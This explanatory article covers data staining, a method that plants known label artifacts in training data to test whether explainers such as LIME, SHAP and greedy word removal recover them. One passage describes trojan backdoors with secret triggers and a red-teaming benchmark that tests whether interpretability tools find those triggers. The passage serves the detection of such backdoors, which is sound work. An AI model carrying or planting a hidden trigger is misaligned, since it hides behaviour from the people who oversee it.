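# Data staining: planting a known artifact in training data to test whether model debugging methods recover it

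## What is data staining, and why is it needed?

Data staining is a way to test methods meant to explain why a machine-learning model made a decision. A tester plants a known fault in the model's training data, then checks whether the explanation method finds it. *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) introduced the name with an invented example. A tester takes a collection of reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and changes the label on every review that mentions cotton candy to positive. A model trained on the altered reviews then labels the sentence "This cotton candy ruined my day" positive. Nothing in the sentence's meaning supports that label, and the tester knows that the words "cotton candy" produced it. A good explanation has to identify those words. If an explanation points to "day" instead, the tester can tell it is wrong without guessing at what goes on inside the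 model.

### Models, shortcuts and explainers

The model in this example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers supply training data instead of writing the sorting rules themselves. Training data is a set of example inputs, each with an answer, called a label. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model can learn any pattern that helps it match them, including spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a feature that goes together with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the question.

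The standard examples of models learning misleading patterns come from medicine. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a real model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care first. The model treated asthma as a sign of low risk because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, which improved their outcomes in the data. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) imagines a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The timestamp predicts cancer very well in that dataset but has no medical value. Developers who suspect the timestamp can compare predictions with and without it, but they turn to explainers to find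 artifacts that nobody has thought of.

An explainer is a method that gives reasons for a model's prediction. Most explainers in this literature do feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to the prediction. Four of these methods appear often. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results, using its coefficients as the scores. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and divides the prediction among them. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, so scores are higher where a small change would affect the output more. Occlusion removes features and scores them by how much the output changes. Its greedy version removes, at each step, the feature that changes the output most.

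These are different definitions of importance, and *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that they can give inconsistent results on the same input. If LIME attributes a prediction to "cotton" and a saliency map attributes it to "ruined", the user needs a way to decide which to trust.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

It is a mistake to choose between explanations by how sensible they look. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Earlier work often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind the judge could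 receive.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explainer's help does not establish faithfulness either. They describe a fictional explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves even though every highlight is random.

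The distinction matters more for language models because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may make these explanations less faithful, but it does not measure this effect.

### Grading without an answer key

Plausibility is no guide to whether an explanation is correct, and we can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons because nobody has a list of them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. Researchers have therefore built indirect tests, and each has a fault that helps explain why staining is useful.

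The easiest test compares one explainer with another and counts agreement as a good sign. For example, researchers have compared attention weights (numbers inside some language models that govern how much each word contributes) with gradients to judge whether the weights are explanations. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) object in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that the reference method is not guaranteed to be faithful either. Two explainers can agree because they share a mistake, and one of them may be right even when they disagree.

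Some explainers, such as LIME, build a small stand-in model. Local fidelity measures how closely the stand-in imitates the real model on inputs near the one being explained. Sippy and colleagues note that each explainer defines "near" differently, so scores for different explainers can't be compared. Greedy occlusion has no local fidelity score because it doesn't build a stand-in.

A third, widely used test deletes the features that the explainer ranked highest and measures how far the model's confidence or accuracy falls. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, or a sentence full of gaps, resembles nothing in the training data, and that alone can lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% when they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. A new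 classifier trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliarity.

Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the worry but find this argument for it too weak. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. Their own argument is about what the score means. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester measures a word's importance by swapping it for a placeholder that never occurred in the training data. The model has learned nothing about the placeholder, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. That arbitrary response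 affects every importance score. Hase and colleagues reduce the problem by including randomly masked copies of the examples in training, which lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This helps only those who can train the model that way.

Deletion also fails in a simple case described by Zhou and colleagues, where a model answers yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test gives that feature no importance.

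### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to fix the deletion test with a method called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The explainer ranks the pixels of every image in both the training and the test set. The tester replaces the top-ranked fraction with a neutral value, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the explainer. Because the new model is trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble its training data. Surprisingly, basic methods such as gradient saliency did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat the random ranking.

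Researchers now disagree about how far to trust those results. Hooker and colleagues conceded that they had scored a different model from the one they had explained, and that redundancy in the data could make a good explanation look bad. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the redundancy problem with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might use only "great", and a faithful explainer would identify that word. But if "great" is removed, a retrained model can infer the sentiment from "liked" with no loss of accuracy, which makes the explainer look bad. Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, ranks the remaining words again after each round of deletion, so that "liked" can be identified and removed too. On one dataset of long texts about diabetes, gradient explanations counted as faithful only under the recursive version.

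Good ROAR scores can also be suspect. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps before running ROAR. The blur uses neither the model nor the images, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. It therefore should not improve a score meant to measure how well a map explains the model. Yet the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant that changes how the tester removes pixels. The likely cause is the shape of the deleted area, because ROAR favors maps that delete whole regions. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained model had 71% accuracy after half the pixels were deleted at random, but 28% after a random rectangle of the same size was deleted, although neither deletion was based on anything about the model.

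In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a 2026 conference paper, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found that ROAR can underrate attribution methods. Many of these methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative ones remain, and the retrained model can learn from them. These features often lie on the pictured object itself, because similar classes share parts. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, discard the rest, and adjust only the model's final layer. They report that this is about 100 times faster than retraining the full model. Speed matters because these tests can require many training runs. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered image datasets for their study and trained five networks for each setting.

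I would not throw ROAR out on this evidence.

A ROAR ranking is weak evidence on its own. More broadly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### Readable models and planted answers

Another option is to test explainers only on models that people can read, such as linear models and small decision trees. The tester can then check an explanation against the model's weights or branches, which show the true reasons for its predictions. But explainers are meant for black-box models, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and success on a readable model may not carry over. In experiments by Sippy and colleagues, greedy occlusion trailed LIME and SHAP on decision trees but led on most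 of the black-box models.

Data staining lets testers check a debugging method against a known answer without needing a model whose workings they can read, because they plant the answer in the training data. The planted pattern is called a stain. A staining function is the rule that changes the labels ("if the review mentions cotton candy, mark it positive"), and a stained model is one that has been trained on the changed data and shown to follow the rule. A clean model, with the same design but trained on unchanged data, can serve as a control. Sippy and colleagues presented data staining as an extension of earlier work that introduced known features into models, including an experiment by Been Kim and colleagues with captions on photographs.

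The planted rule is the right answer for a debugging method to recover only if the model learned that rule, and a model can sometimes get the same labels from another feature that happens to accompany the stain. Madsen and colleagues judged planted correlations the most valid of the alternatives to ROAR that they reviewed, but limited in scope, because a model may behave quite differently on inputs with the planted pattern than on inputs without it.

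### The same idea under other names

Few later researchers use the word "staining", and the related methods differ mainly in what the tester alters. Sippy and colleagues change only the labels, while decoy datasets change only the inputs. Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits by adding a small grey square to a corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square indicates the digit; in the test images, the shade is random. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, compared with 98% and 96% on the ordinary digits, so it had plainly come to depend on the squares. The digit is still legible in every image, though, so a model could have learned to read it instead. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) uses the same squares on pictures of clothing.

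Semi-synthetic benchmarks start from real data and build in a known answer, often by altering inputs and labels together. Zhou and colleagues, who call their datasets "semi-natural", first reassign labels at random, which weakens the link between the original content and the answer. They then add a watermark or a blur that matches the new label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applies the idea to text. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects into scenes and tests only whether the explainer correctly identifies which of two features matters more to which model. *AttributionLab* makes everything synthetic, which gives the tester full control, but the setting may look primitive, according to the paper itself.

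Implanted trojans come from computer security, where an attacker trains a model to respond to a secret trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used triggers that people can recognise and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. Some triggers were patches stuck onto images, and others were changes of visual style. The "natural feature" trojans, made by changing only labels, were the closest to a stain. For instance, photographs that happened to contain a fork were relabelled "cicada". The four natural triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of validation images, while every patch worked on more than 90%. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which reused this benchmark, treats trojan discovery as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools.

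Model organisms are language models that researchers train to have a known behaviour, to test methods on. The behaviour can be broader than a response to one word or patch, in which case there may be no particular part of the input that should get a high attribution score.

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "staining" in an unrelated sense, to mean hiding a behaviour in a model so that the model's owner can later identify the model.

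## How does the original procedure work?

Sippy and colleagues start with an ordinary labelled dataset, D. Each item in it is a pair (x, y), where x is a text and y is its label. The staining function g takes such a pair and returns a label, which may be the original one or a new one. Applying g to every pair produces the stained dataset:

D′ = {(x, g(x, y)) : (x, y) in D}

The texts in D′ are exactly those in D. Some of the labels differ, and the tester knows which ones and why. One round of the test then goes like this:

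1. Pick a staining function g at random from a family of similar rules.
2. Use g to turn the training set D into D′.
3. Train a model h on D′.
4. On texts held out of training, compare h's predictions with the labels that g gives. If they disagree too often, throw the model away and try again with a new g.
5. Select some of the held-out texts and run the explainer on h's prediction for each one.
6. Score each explanation by how well it matches the planted rule, and average the scores.

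The tester runs N rounds, drawing a new g for each, and averages the results to get the explainer's faithfulness score. Averaging limits the effect of a bad draw, such as a planted word that nearly always appears alongside another word the model could use instead.

Unlike ROAR, the procedure tests every explainer on the same models, so adding another explainer requires no extra training.

Step 6 compares the explainer's explanation of a prediction with the one that follows from g (for example, "the review contains the words 'cotton candy'"). The comparison makes sense only if both use the same vocabulary, so the explainer's output must be in terms of the model's input features, which here are words. The procedure works with any type of model and any explainer that meets this requirement, and nobody has to annotate the texts by hand.

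### The planted rule

Many rules could serve as g. The experiments use a simple family of IF-THEN rules about which words a text contains. Let F be a small set of words, and let D_F be the training texts that contain all of them. The rule is:

g(x, y) = the minority class of D_F, if x contains every word in F; otherwise y

The minority class is whichever label is less common among those texts before staining. If 100 phone reviews contain both words in F, and 86 are positive and 14 negative, the rule labels all 100 negative, which changes 86 labels. A rule that assigned the majority class would change only 14, so a model could get most of the 100 right by judging sentiment, without learning anything about the planted words.

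Because g changes only labels, the tester has to choose words for F that already occur in the reviews. A random draw might include "excellent", which is a legitimate sign of a positive review. Assigning the minority class makes the stain contradict what the words would normally suggest when they appear together. Sippy and colleagues say they chose the minority class to keep biases already in the data from interfering with the planted one.

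Drawing F at random from the vocabulary makes it easy to produce new stains, and the size of F controls how complex they are. The experiments used two words because one-word stains produced no significant differences between the explainers. This fits a later theoretical result in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), which shows that when a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of one and every other word zero. One-word stains are too easy to separate a good explainer from a mediocre one. Two-word stains are harder because the explainer has to find both words.

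Longer rules would be harder still, but they also leave the model fewer examples to learn from. If two words each appear independently in one review out of 20, both appear in one out of 400, or 125 reviews in a collection of 50,000. Requiring a third such word would cut the number to about six.

### Why only changed labels count

For step 5, Sippy and colleagues use only held-out texts whose label g changes, meaning those where g(x, y) ≠ y. In the phone example, this excludes the 14 reviews that were already negative, because g leaves their label unchanged. The stained model should classify these reviews as negative too, but that prediction could come from the planted words, from a complaint in the review, such as a dead battery, or from both. If an explainer highlights "dead", it may well be right about the model, yet the score would count this as a miss.

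Reviews with changed labels are less ambiguous. Their writers liked the phone, so the rest of the text suggests a positive label. If the model still predicts "negative", the planted words are the most likely cause, though the model might have misclassified the review without them. Sippy and colleagues claim only that the stain is more likely to drive the prediction in these cases.

### A worked example

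In an invented example, F contains the words "cousin" and "screen", and the minority class is negative. A held-out review reads, "My cousin loves the bright screen and the great sound." Its true label is positive, but g changes it to negative. The stained model follows the rule and gives the review a 0.88 probability of being negative.

Greedy removal starts by deleting each word in turn and recording the new probability. Without "screen" it falls to 0.35, and without "cousin" to 0.40. Without "great" it rises to 0.95, because that word was evidence for a positive label. Deleting "screen" makes the biggest difference, so "screen" goes to the top of the list and stays deleted. The search then repeats from 0.35. Deleting "cousin" as well lowers the probability to 0.05, a change of 0.30. Deleting "great" instead raises it to 0.60, a change of 0.25, so "cousin" comes second.

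The score for this explanation is its recall, the share of the planted words that appear among the explainer's b highest-ranked words:

recall = |F ∩ top-b| / |F|

The vertical bars stand for the number of words in a set, and b is the budget, or how many words the explainer may name. Here is the recall for greedy removal and for two other invented explainers on the same review:

| Explainer | Five highest-ranked words, in order | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 |
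|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | screen, cousin, great, loves, bright | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explainer A | screen, great, loves, cousin, bright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explainer B | great, loves, screen, bright, sound | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No explainer can score above 0.5 with a budget of one, because one word is only half of F. A perfect explanation scores 1 at a budget of two and at any larger budget. Sippy and colleagues treat F as an unordered set because the rule needs both planted words and there is no reason to rank one above the other. Recall doesn't penalize wrong words on the list, so it can't measure false alarms.

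The tester averages recall across reviews, then across stains. Suppose the tester explains 50 reviews for this stain, and an explainer with a budget of three finds both planted words in 30 of them, one word in 15, and neither in 5. Its average recall is (30 × 1 + 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0) / 50 = 0.75. If its averages for four other stains are 0.92, 0.60, 0.81 and 0.72, its final score at that budget is the mean of all five, 0.76.

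### The experiment

Sippy and colleagues ran the procedure on three collections of reviews labelled positive or negative. IMDb has 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive. The Amazon set has 173,000 mobile phone reviews, 86% positive, and Goodreads has 555,317 book reviews, 91% positive. The strongest correlation between the appearances of any two words was 0.62 in IMDb, 0.60 in Amazon and 0.38 in Goodreads, so no two words always appeared together.

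They trained five types of classifier on each collection. Logistic regression gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. A decision tree sorts a review through a series of yes-or-no checks. People can read both directly. The other three served as black boxes. Random forests average the outputs of many trees. Gradient boosted trees, here a version called XGBoost, add up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Multilayer perceptrons are small neural networks. The models received each review as a bag of words, a record of which words it contains that ignores their order. Removing a word changes this record only mildly, because most words are missing from most reviews anyway.

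The three explainers were LIME, SHAP and greedy word removal. Sippy and colleagues describe SHAP as a special case of LIME whose settings guarantee certain properties, such as scores that add up to the model's output.

For each combination of collection and classifier type, they used five random seeds. With each seed, they picked a pair of words, trained a stained model, and tested all three explainers on it. That makes 75 stained models, not counting any that failed the check in step 4. To save computing time, they explained 50 randomly chosen reviews per seed. They describe the resulting confidence intervals as reasonably tight, but the 250 reviews behind each average come from only five pairs of words. A pattern that recurs across collections and classifiers therefore deserves more trust than any single comparison.

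### Did the models follow the rule?

A stained model had to agree with g on at least 90% of the texts that contained both planted words, and average agreement was 95%. Across the whole dataset, the stained models were about as accurate as clean models of the same type, so they had learned the exception and could still classify ordinary reviews.

A model can pass the threshold even if it sometimes ignores the stain. Suppose 100 held-out reviews contain both words and g changes the labels of 50. A model could ignore the stain on 10 of those 50 and still pass. The test selects reviews by what g does to their labels, regardless of the model's predictions, so those 10 could be among the reviews it scores. An explainer that correctly gave the planted words little importance on them would lose points. At the average agreement of 95%, this could affect at most 5 of the 50. All three explainers are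 tested on the same reviews, so the problem should lower their scores more than it changes their ranking.

Sippy and colleagues ran a further check on the two readable model types. They took the true explanation from the model itself and scored it as if an explainer had produced it. It received the highest possible score on every collection and every seed. This showed that the planted words were the most important ones inside those models, and that the recall formula gave full credit to an explanation that named them. This check was impossible on the black-box models, so the evidence that they had learned the stain was the agreement between their predictions and g.

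### Which explainer did best?

No explainer had the best recall in every comparison. Greedy removal was the best or among the best in most comparisons on black-box models, but it consistently did worse than LIME and SHAP on decision trees. The three showed no significant difference on logistic regression. Sippy and colleagues plot recall for budgets of one to five but give no table of values, so their results show the order of the explainers more clearly than the size of the gaps.

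The three methods tie on logistic regression because the model just adds up word weights. It can't contain a rule that applies only when two words appear together, but it can approximate one. In the phone example, the ordinary words might add 3 points in favour of a positive label, while "screen" subtracts 2.6 and "cousin" subtracts 2.4. With only one of the planted words, the total stays above zero and the review counts as positive. With both, it drops to −2 and the review counts as negative. (These totals produce the probabilities in the worked example.) Deleting a word always shifts the total by that word's weight, whatever else is missing, so three methods that estimate the importance of single words should produce much the same ranking.

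Greedy removal had already done badly on decision trees in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review. They measured how many of those words each explainer recovered. LIME found more than 90% on both types of model. Greedy removal found far fewer on the trees because, they explain, changing one feature at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction.

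Greedy removal may miss one word of a two-word stain that a tree has learned. Suppose the tree checks for "screen", then for "cousin", and predicts "negative" only if it finds both. Deleting "screen" changes the prediction to "positive", so greedy removal finds that word at once. But with "screen" gone, the tree never reaches its check for "cousin", so deleting "cousin" changes nothing. If the search removes words one after another, it will fill the rest of its list with words that matter elsewhere in the tree, and recall may stay at 0.5 however large the budget.

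LIME avoids this problem because it deletes many random combinations of words from the original review. In a simplified version of the calculation, the tree outputs 1 if both planted words are present and 0 otherwise, and each copy of the review keeps each word with probability one half. Half of the copies that keep "cousin" also keep "screen", so their average output is 0.5, while copies without "cousin" always give 0. A linear fit scores "cousin" by the difference, 0.5. By the same reasoning, "screen" also gets 0.5 and every other word gets 0. The real LIME draws its copies differently and gives more weight to those closest to the original, but *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* shows that, for simple trees, it still gives large scores to the words in the rule and small ones to the rest. SHAP also divides the credit equally between the two planted words, since neither can trigger the stain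 without the other.

### Why did greedy removal lead on the black boxes?

Sippy and colleagues found this result surprising because their stain depends on an interaction between two words. Greedy removal does not account for interactions when it measures importance, whereas LIME and SHAP are supposed to. Sippy and colleagues do not explain the result.

The form of the stain probably explains much of this result. Every scored review contains both planted words, and the rule fails if either is missing, so at least the first deletion of a planted word is very informative. The second is also informative if one planted word alone still pushes the model partway towards "negative", as it did in the worked example. Forests, boosted trees and neural networks are more likely than a single tree to respond this way because they combine many small contributions. LIME and SHAP estimate scores for all the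 words in a long review from a limited sample of random deletions. If a black-box model responds slightly to hundreds of words, those estimates may be too noisy to rank the planted pair first. The experiment did not test either explanation.

A small change to the rule could reverse the ranking. If g changed the label when a review contained either planted word, instead of requiring both, deleting one word from a review with both would leave the prediction unchanged. Zhou and colleagues pointed out this weakness of deletion. Greedy removal would then have no basis for picking either word at its first step. The simplified LIME calculation would still give each word 0.5, because the output is always 1 when "cousin" is present and averages 0.5 when it is absent. SHAP would again split the credit equally. In this idealised case, LIME and SHAP find an "either" stain as readily as a "both" stain,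 while greedy removal can miss it. The 2020 result is good evidence about stains that require two words together, but it is not a general ranking of explainers.

SHAP consistently did worse than the other explainers on XGBoost. This may be partly because Sippy and colleagues used the general version of SHAP, which treats the model as a black box. They suggest that TreeSHAP, a specialised version better suited to ensembles of trees, might have narrowed the gap. The choice of version can't fully explain the result, because random forests are also ensembles of trees, and the general version did not show the same weakness on them.

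Sippy and colleagues tested only texts with two possible labels and one simple class of stains. They say this setting may suit greedy removal better than medical records or images, where the inputs and their interactions are more complex. They recommend using the scores only to compare explainers with one another, because correlated words can lower a faithful explainer's score. They measured only faithfulness, and they note that people choosing an explainer for real use should consider other qualities too.

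The original researchers hoped that others would try new kinds of stain and other tasks, including natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this a year later in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). They left the labels unchanged and planted the stain in the text instead, starting sentences with words such as "Indeed" or "Though" depending on the label.

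## How can one tell that the model relies on the planted artifact?

The agreement check in the original procedure compares only the outputs of the model and the rule, so it doesn't prove that the model follows the rule. Suppose the software that prepares the reviews splits "wi-fi" into "wi" and "fi", which then always appear together, and a tester plants a one-word stain on "wi". A model that looks for "fi" makes the same predictions on every review in the collection as one that looks for "wi", so the agreement check can't distinguish them. If the model uses "fi", an explainer with a budget of one word scores zero for correctly putting "fi" first and would get full marks for wrongly putting "wi" first.

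Sippy and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, with a planted feature f and a second feature f' that always accompanies it.

Perfect pairs like "wi" and "fi" are rare, and the 2020 collections contained none. But the agreement check can also miss a model's reliance on the wrong word if that word appears in every review with the planted word, even if it appears in other reviews too. Suppose 2% of phone reviews mention "SIM", 5% mention "card", and every review with "SIM" also has "card". The correlation between the two words is then about 0.62, no higher than the strongest correlation in the 2020 film reviews. If the tester stains "SIM", a model that reacts to "card" will agree with the rule on every review that contains "SIM", and the agreement check covers only those reviews. The model may go wrong on the 3% of reviews that mention some other card, such as a memory card. Training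 to reduce those errors would favor "SIM", but they lower overall accuracy by at most three points, so a tester could easily miss them.

### Does repetition solve the problem?

Sippy and colleagues use repeated trials with random stains to limit the problem. They consider two explainers that each identify either f or f'. In a single trial, there is a 25% chance that the first identifies f' and the second identifies f, which makes the first look worse. The chance of this happening in all n trials is 1/4^n, which quickly approaches zero as n grows.

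The calculation is correct but doesn't apply here, because the tester ranks explainers by their average scores. To have the lower average, an explainer only has to lose more trials than it wins, not all of them.

If two explainers each pick f or f' by coin toss, each trial has four equally likely outcomes: both name f, both name f', only the first names f, or only the second does. Five trials therefore have 4^5 = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The explainers tie in 252 of these, and the first trails in half of the other 772, which is 386, or about 38% of all outcomes. The chance that it loses all five trials is 1 in 1,024.

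More trials make a tie less likely, so the chance that the first explainer trails rises towards one half. But the gap between the averages shrinks. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 1/√(2n).

| Trials | Chance that the first explainer loses every trial | Chance that it trails on average | Typical gap between average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 38% | 0.32 |
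| 20 | under one in a trillion | 44% | 0.16 |
| 100 | practically zero | 47% | 0.07 |

Repetition still helps, because a real difference of 0.2 between two explainers would stand out from the noise after 100 trials but not after five. But the tester has to look at the size of the difference and its uncertainty, because the order alone means little. The 38% figure shows why the 2020 experiment's five stains per comparison can't reliably rank explainers with similar scores. It doesn't estimate that experiment's error rate, because the experiment's words were only partly correlated and its scores were averages over many reviews.

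A worse case is an explainer that favours the planted feature, f, whatever the model uses. Suppose the model uses f in half the trials and another feature, f', in the other half. A faithful explainer names whichever one the model used, so its average score approaches 0.5. An explainer that always names f scores 1 every time. After five trials, the faithful explainer has the lower average with probability 97% (31/32), and more trials make this wrong ranking even more likely.

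Drawing the stain at random gives some protection here. If the tester is as likely to plant "fi" as "wi", an explainer that always picks the alphabetically first word has no advantage on average. The protection fails when planted features share a trait that the other features lack. A watermark, for instance, has sharper edges than most of the photograph around it, so an explainer that highlights sharp edges will find it even if the model doesn't use it.

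### Comparing behaviour with and without the artifact

These cases need a reliance check, a test independent of the explainer that shows whether the model uses the planted artifact. The simplest kind compares the model's behaviour with the artifact present and absent. In the "SIM" example, the tester can look at reviews that mention a card but not a SIM. The planted rule doesn't change the labels of these reviews, so a model that follows the rule should classify them by sentiment. If the model keeps classifying favourable memory-card reviews as negative, it has learned the wrong word, and the tester can discard it before scoring any explainer.

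There are no such reviews for "wi" and "fi", so the tester would have to delete one half of the pair. The model's response to a fragment that never appeared in training may be arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues warned about placeholders. It may be more sensible to treat the pair as one feature and give credit for either word.

The comparison is easier when the tester adds the artifact, because the tester can then add or remove a watermark without changing the rest of the photograph. The training data also contains images both with and without the mark. If a model labels 96% of marked photographs positive, but only 8% of the same photographs without the mark, the 88-point difference is strong evidence that the model relies on the mark. Testers of language models similarly compare a model's behaviour with and without a trigger phrase.

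However, the rest of the image may be enough for the same answer, so a large difference doesn't show that the model uses only the artifact, and a small one doesn't show that the model ignores it. In a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the backgrounds of dog and bird photographs perfectly matched the label. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from high accuracy on the background alone that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. The animal therefore served as f', and an explainer that highlighted it might have been right.

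### Making the planted feature unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by changing the data so that no model can reach high accuracy without the planted feature. They do this in two steps, label reassignment and input manipulation.

In a task with two classes, the tester first keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. Even a model that recognises every original class perfectly now has an expected accuracy of at most

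p* = max(r, 1 − r)

The tester then alters each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. Because the tester does this after flipping labels, the mark carries information about the new label that the original content does not. Any model whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must be using the mark.

With 200 test X-rays and r = 0.7, the tester flips about 30% of the labels at random and then stamps every image whose new label is "cancer". A perfect radiologist who ignored the stamp would match the new label on about 140 images, while a model that used the stamp could match all 200. If a trained model matches 180, or 90%, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a model limited to an expected accuracy of 70% would do that well less than once in ten billion attempts. A smaller test set gives weaker evidence. With only 20 images, such a model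 would match 18 or more about 3.5% of the time.

For more than two classes, the tester uses a table of the probabilities that each old label becomes each new one. Without the planted feature, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the largest probability in the table.

The method also has to allow for a model that uses the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can identify a negative image by the empty space at the top. An explainer that highlights this space is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere in the "joint effective region", which combines all the places where any of the manipulations could change the image.

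They measure an explanation by its attribution percentage:

Attr% = (sum of |s_i| inside the region) / (sum of |s_i| over the whole input)

Here s_i is the score the explainer gives to feature i. With r = 0.5, the original content has no information about the new label, so nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region if the model is nearly perfect.

At higher values of r, the original content is informative too, and there is no single correct percentage of credit for the mark. Zhou and colleagues derive a range from the Shapley value, the rule for dividing credit that SHAP is based on. It averages how much a group of features raises accuracy when added first and when added last. For a perfect model, adding the mark first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Adding it last raises accuracy from at most r to 1, a gain of at least 1 − r. Dividing the average of these two gains by the total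 gain of 0.5 gives the mark a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is at least 80% of the credit when r = 0.7.

### What the guaranteed tests found

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, in pairs that a classifier easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They planted five kinds of artifact: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. They then trained 100 models with r = 0.5, each on a random pair of species and a random artifact. They compared explainers only on the 70 models that reached more than 95% accuracy, since planting an artifact does not guarantee that a model will rely on it.

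The explainers were gradient saliency, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and GradCAM uses the activations of the network's filters. None consistently put nearly all its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a random map would have put about 40%. SHAP therefore did better than chance, but almost a third of its attribution went to parts of the image that could not have produced the model's high accuracy.

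The 5% error rate allowed for these models does not account for the explainers' poor results. Zhou and colleagues concede that a model with imperfect accuracy may sometimes respond to features outside the region, but they argue that this effect is small compared with the attribution missing from the region.

The explainers' attributions also mostly failed to track changes in reliance. As a model's accuracy rises during training with r = 0.5, it must be relying more on the artifact, so attribution to the artifact's region should rise too. It rose clearly with SHAP for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and artifacts. In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, so it should give less attribution to an artifact as the original content becomes more informative, but it did so only for the watermark.

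Their text experiments used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so only the articles could predict the label. A model with attention weights reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The attention weights therefore gave almost no sign that the model was using the articles.

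The model's design may be partly responsible. It first runs a recurrent network over the whole review in both directions, so information about an article can spread to the positions of neighbouring words before the model assigns attention. A high weight on "bitterness" could then reflect the "the" in front of it. This explanation wouldn't make the weights any more useful to someone looking for the artifact.

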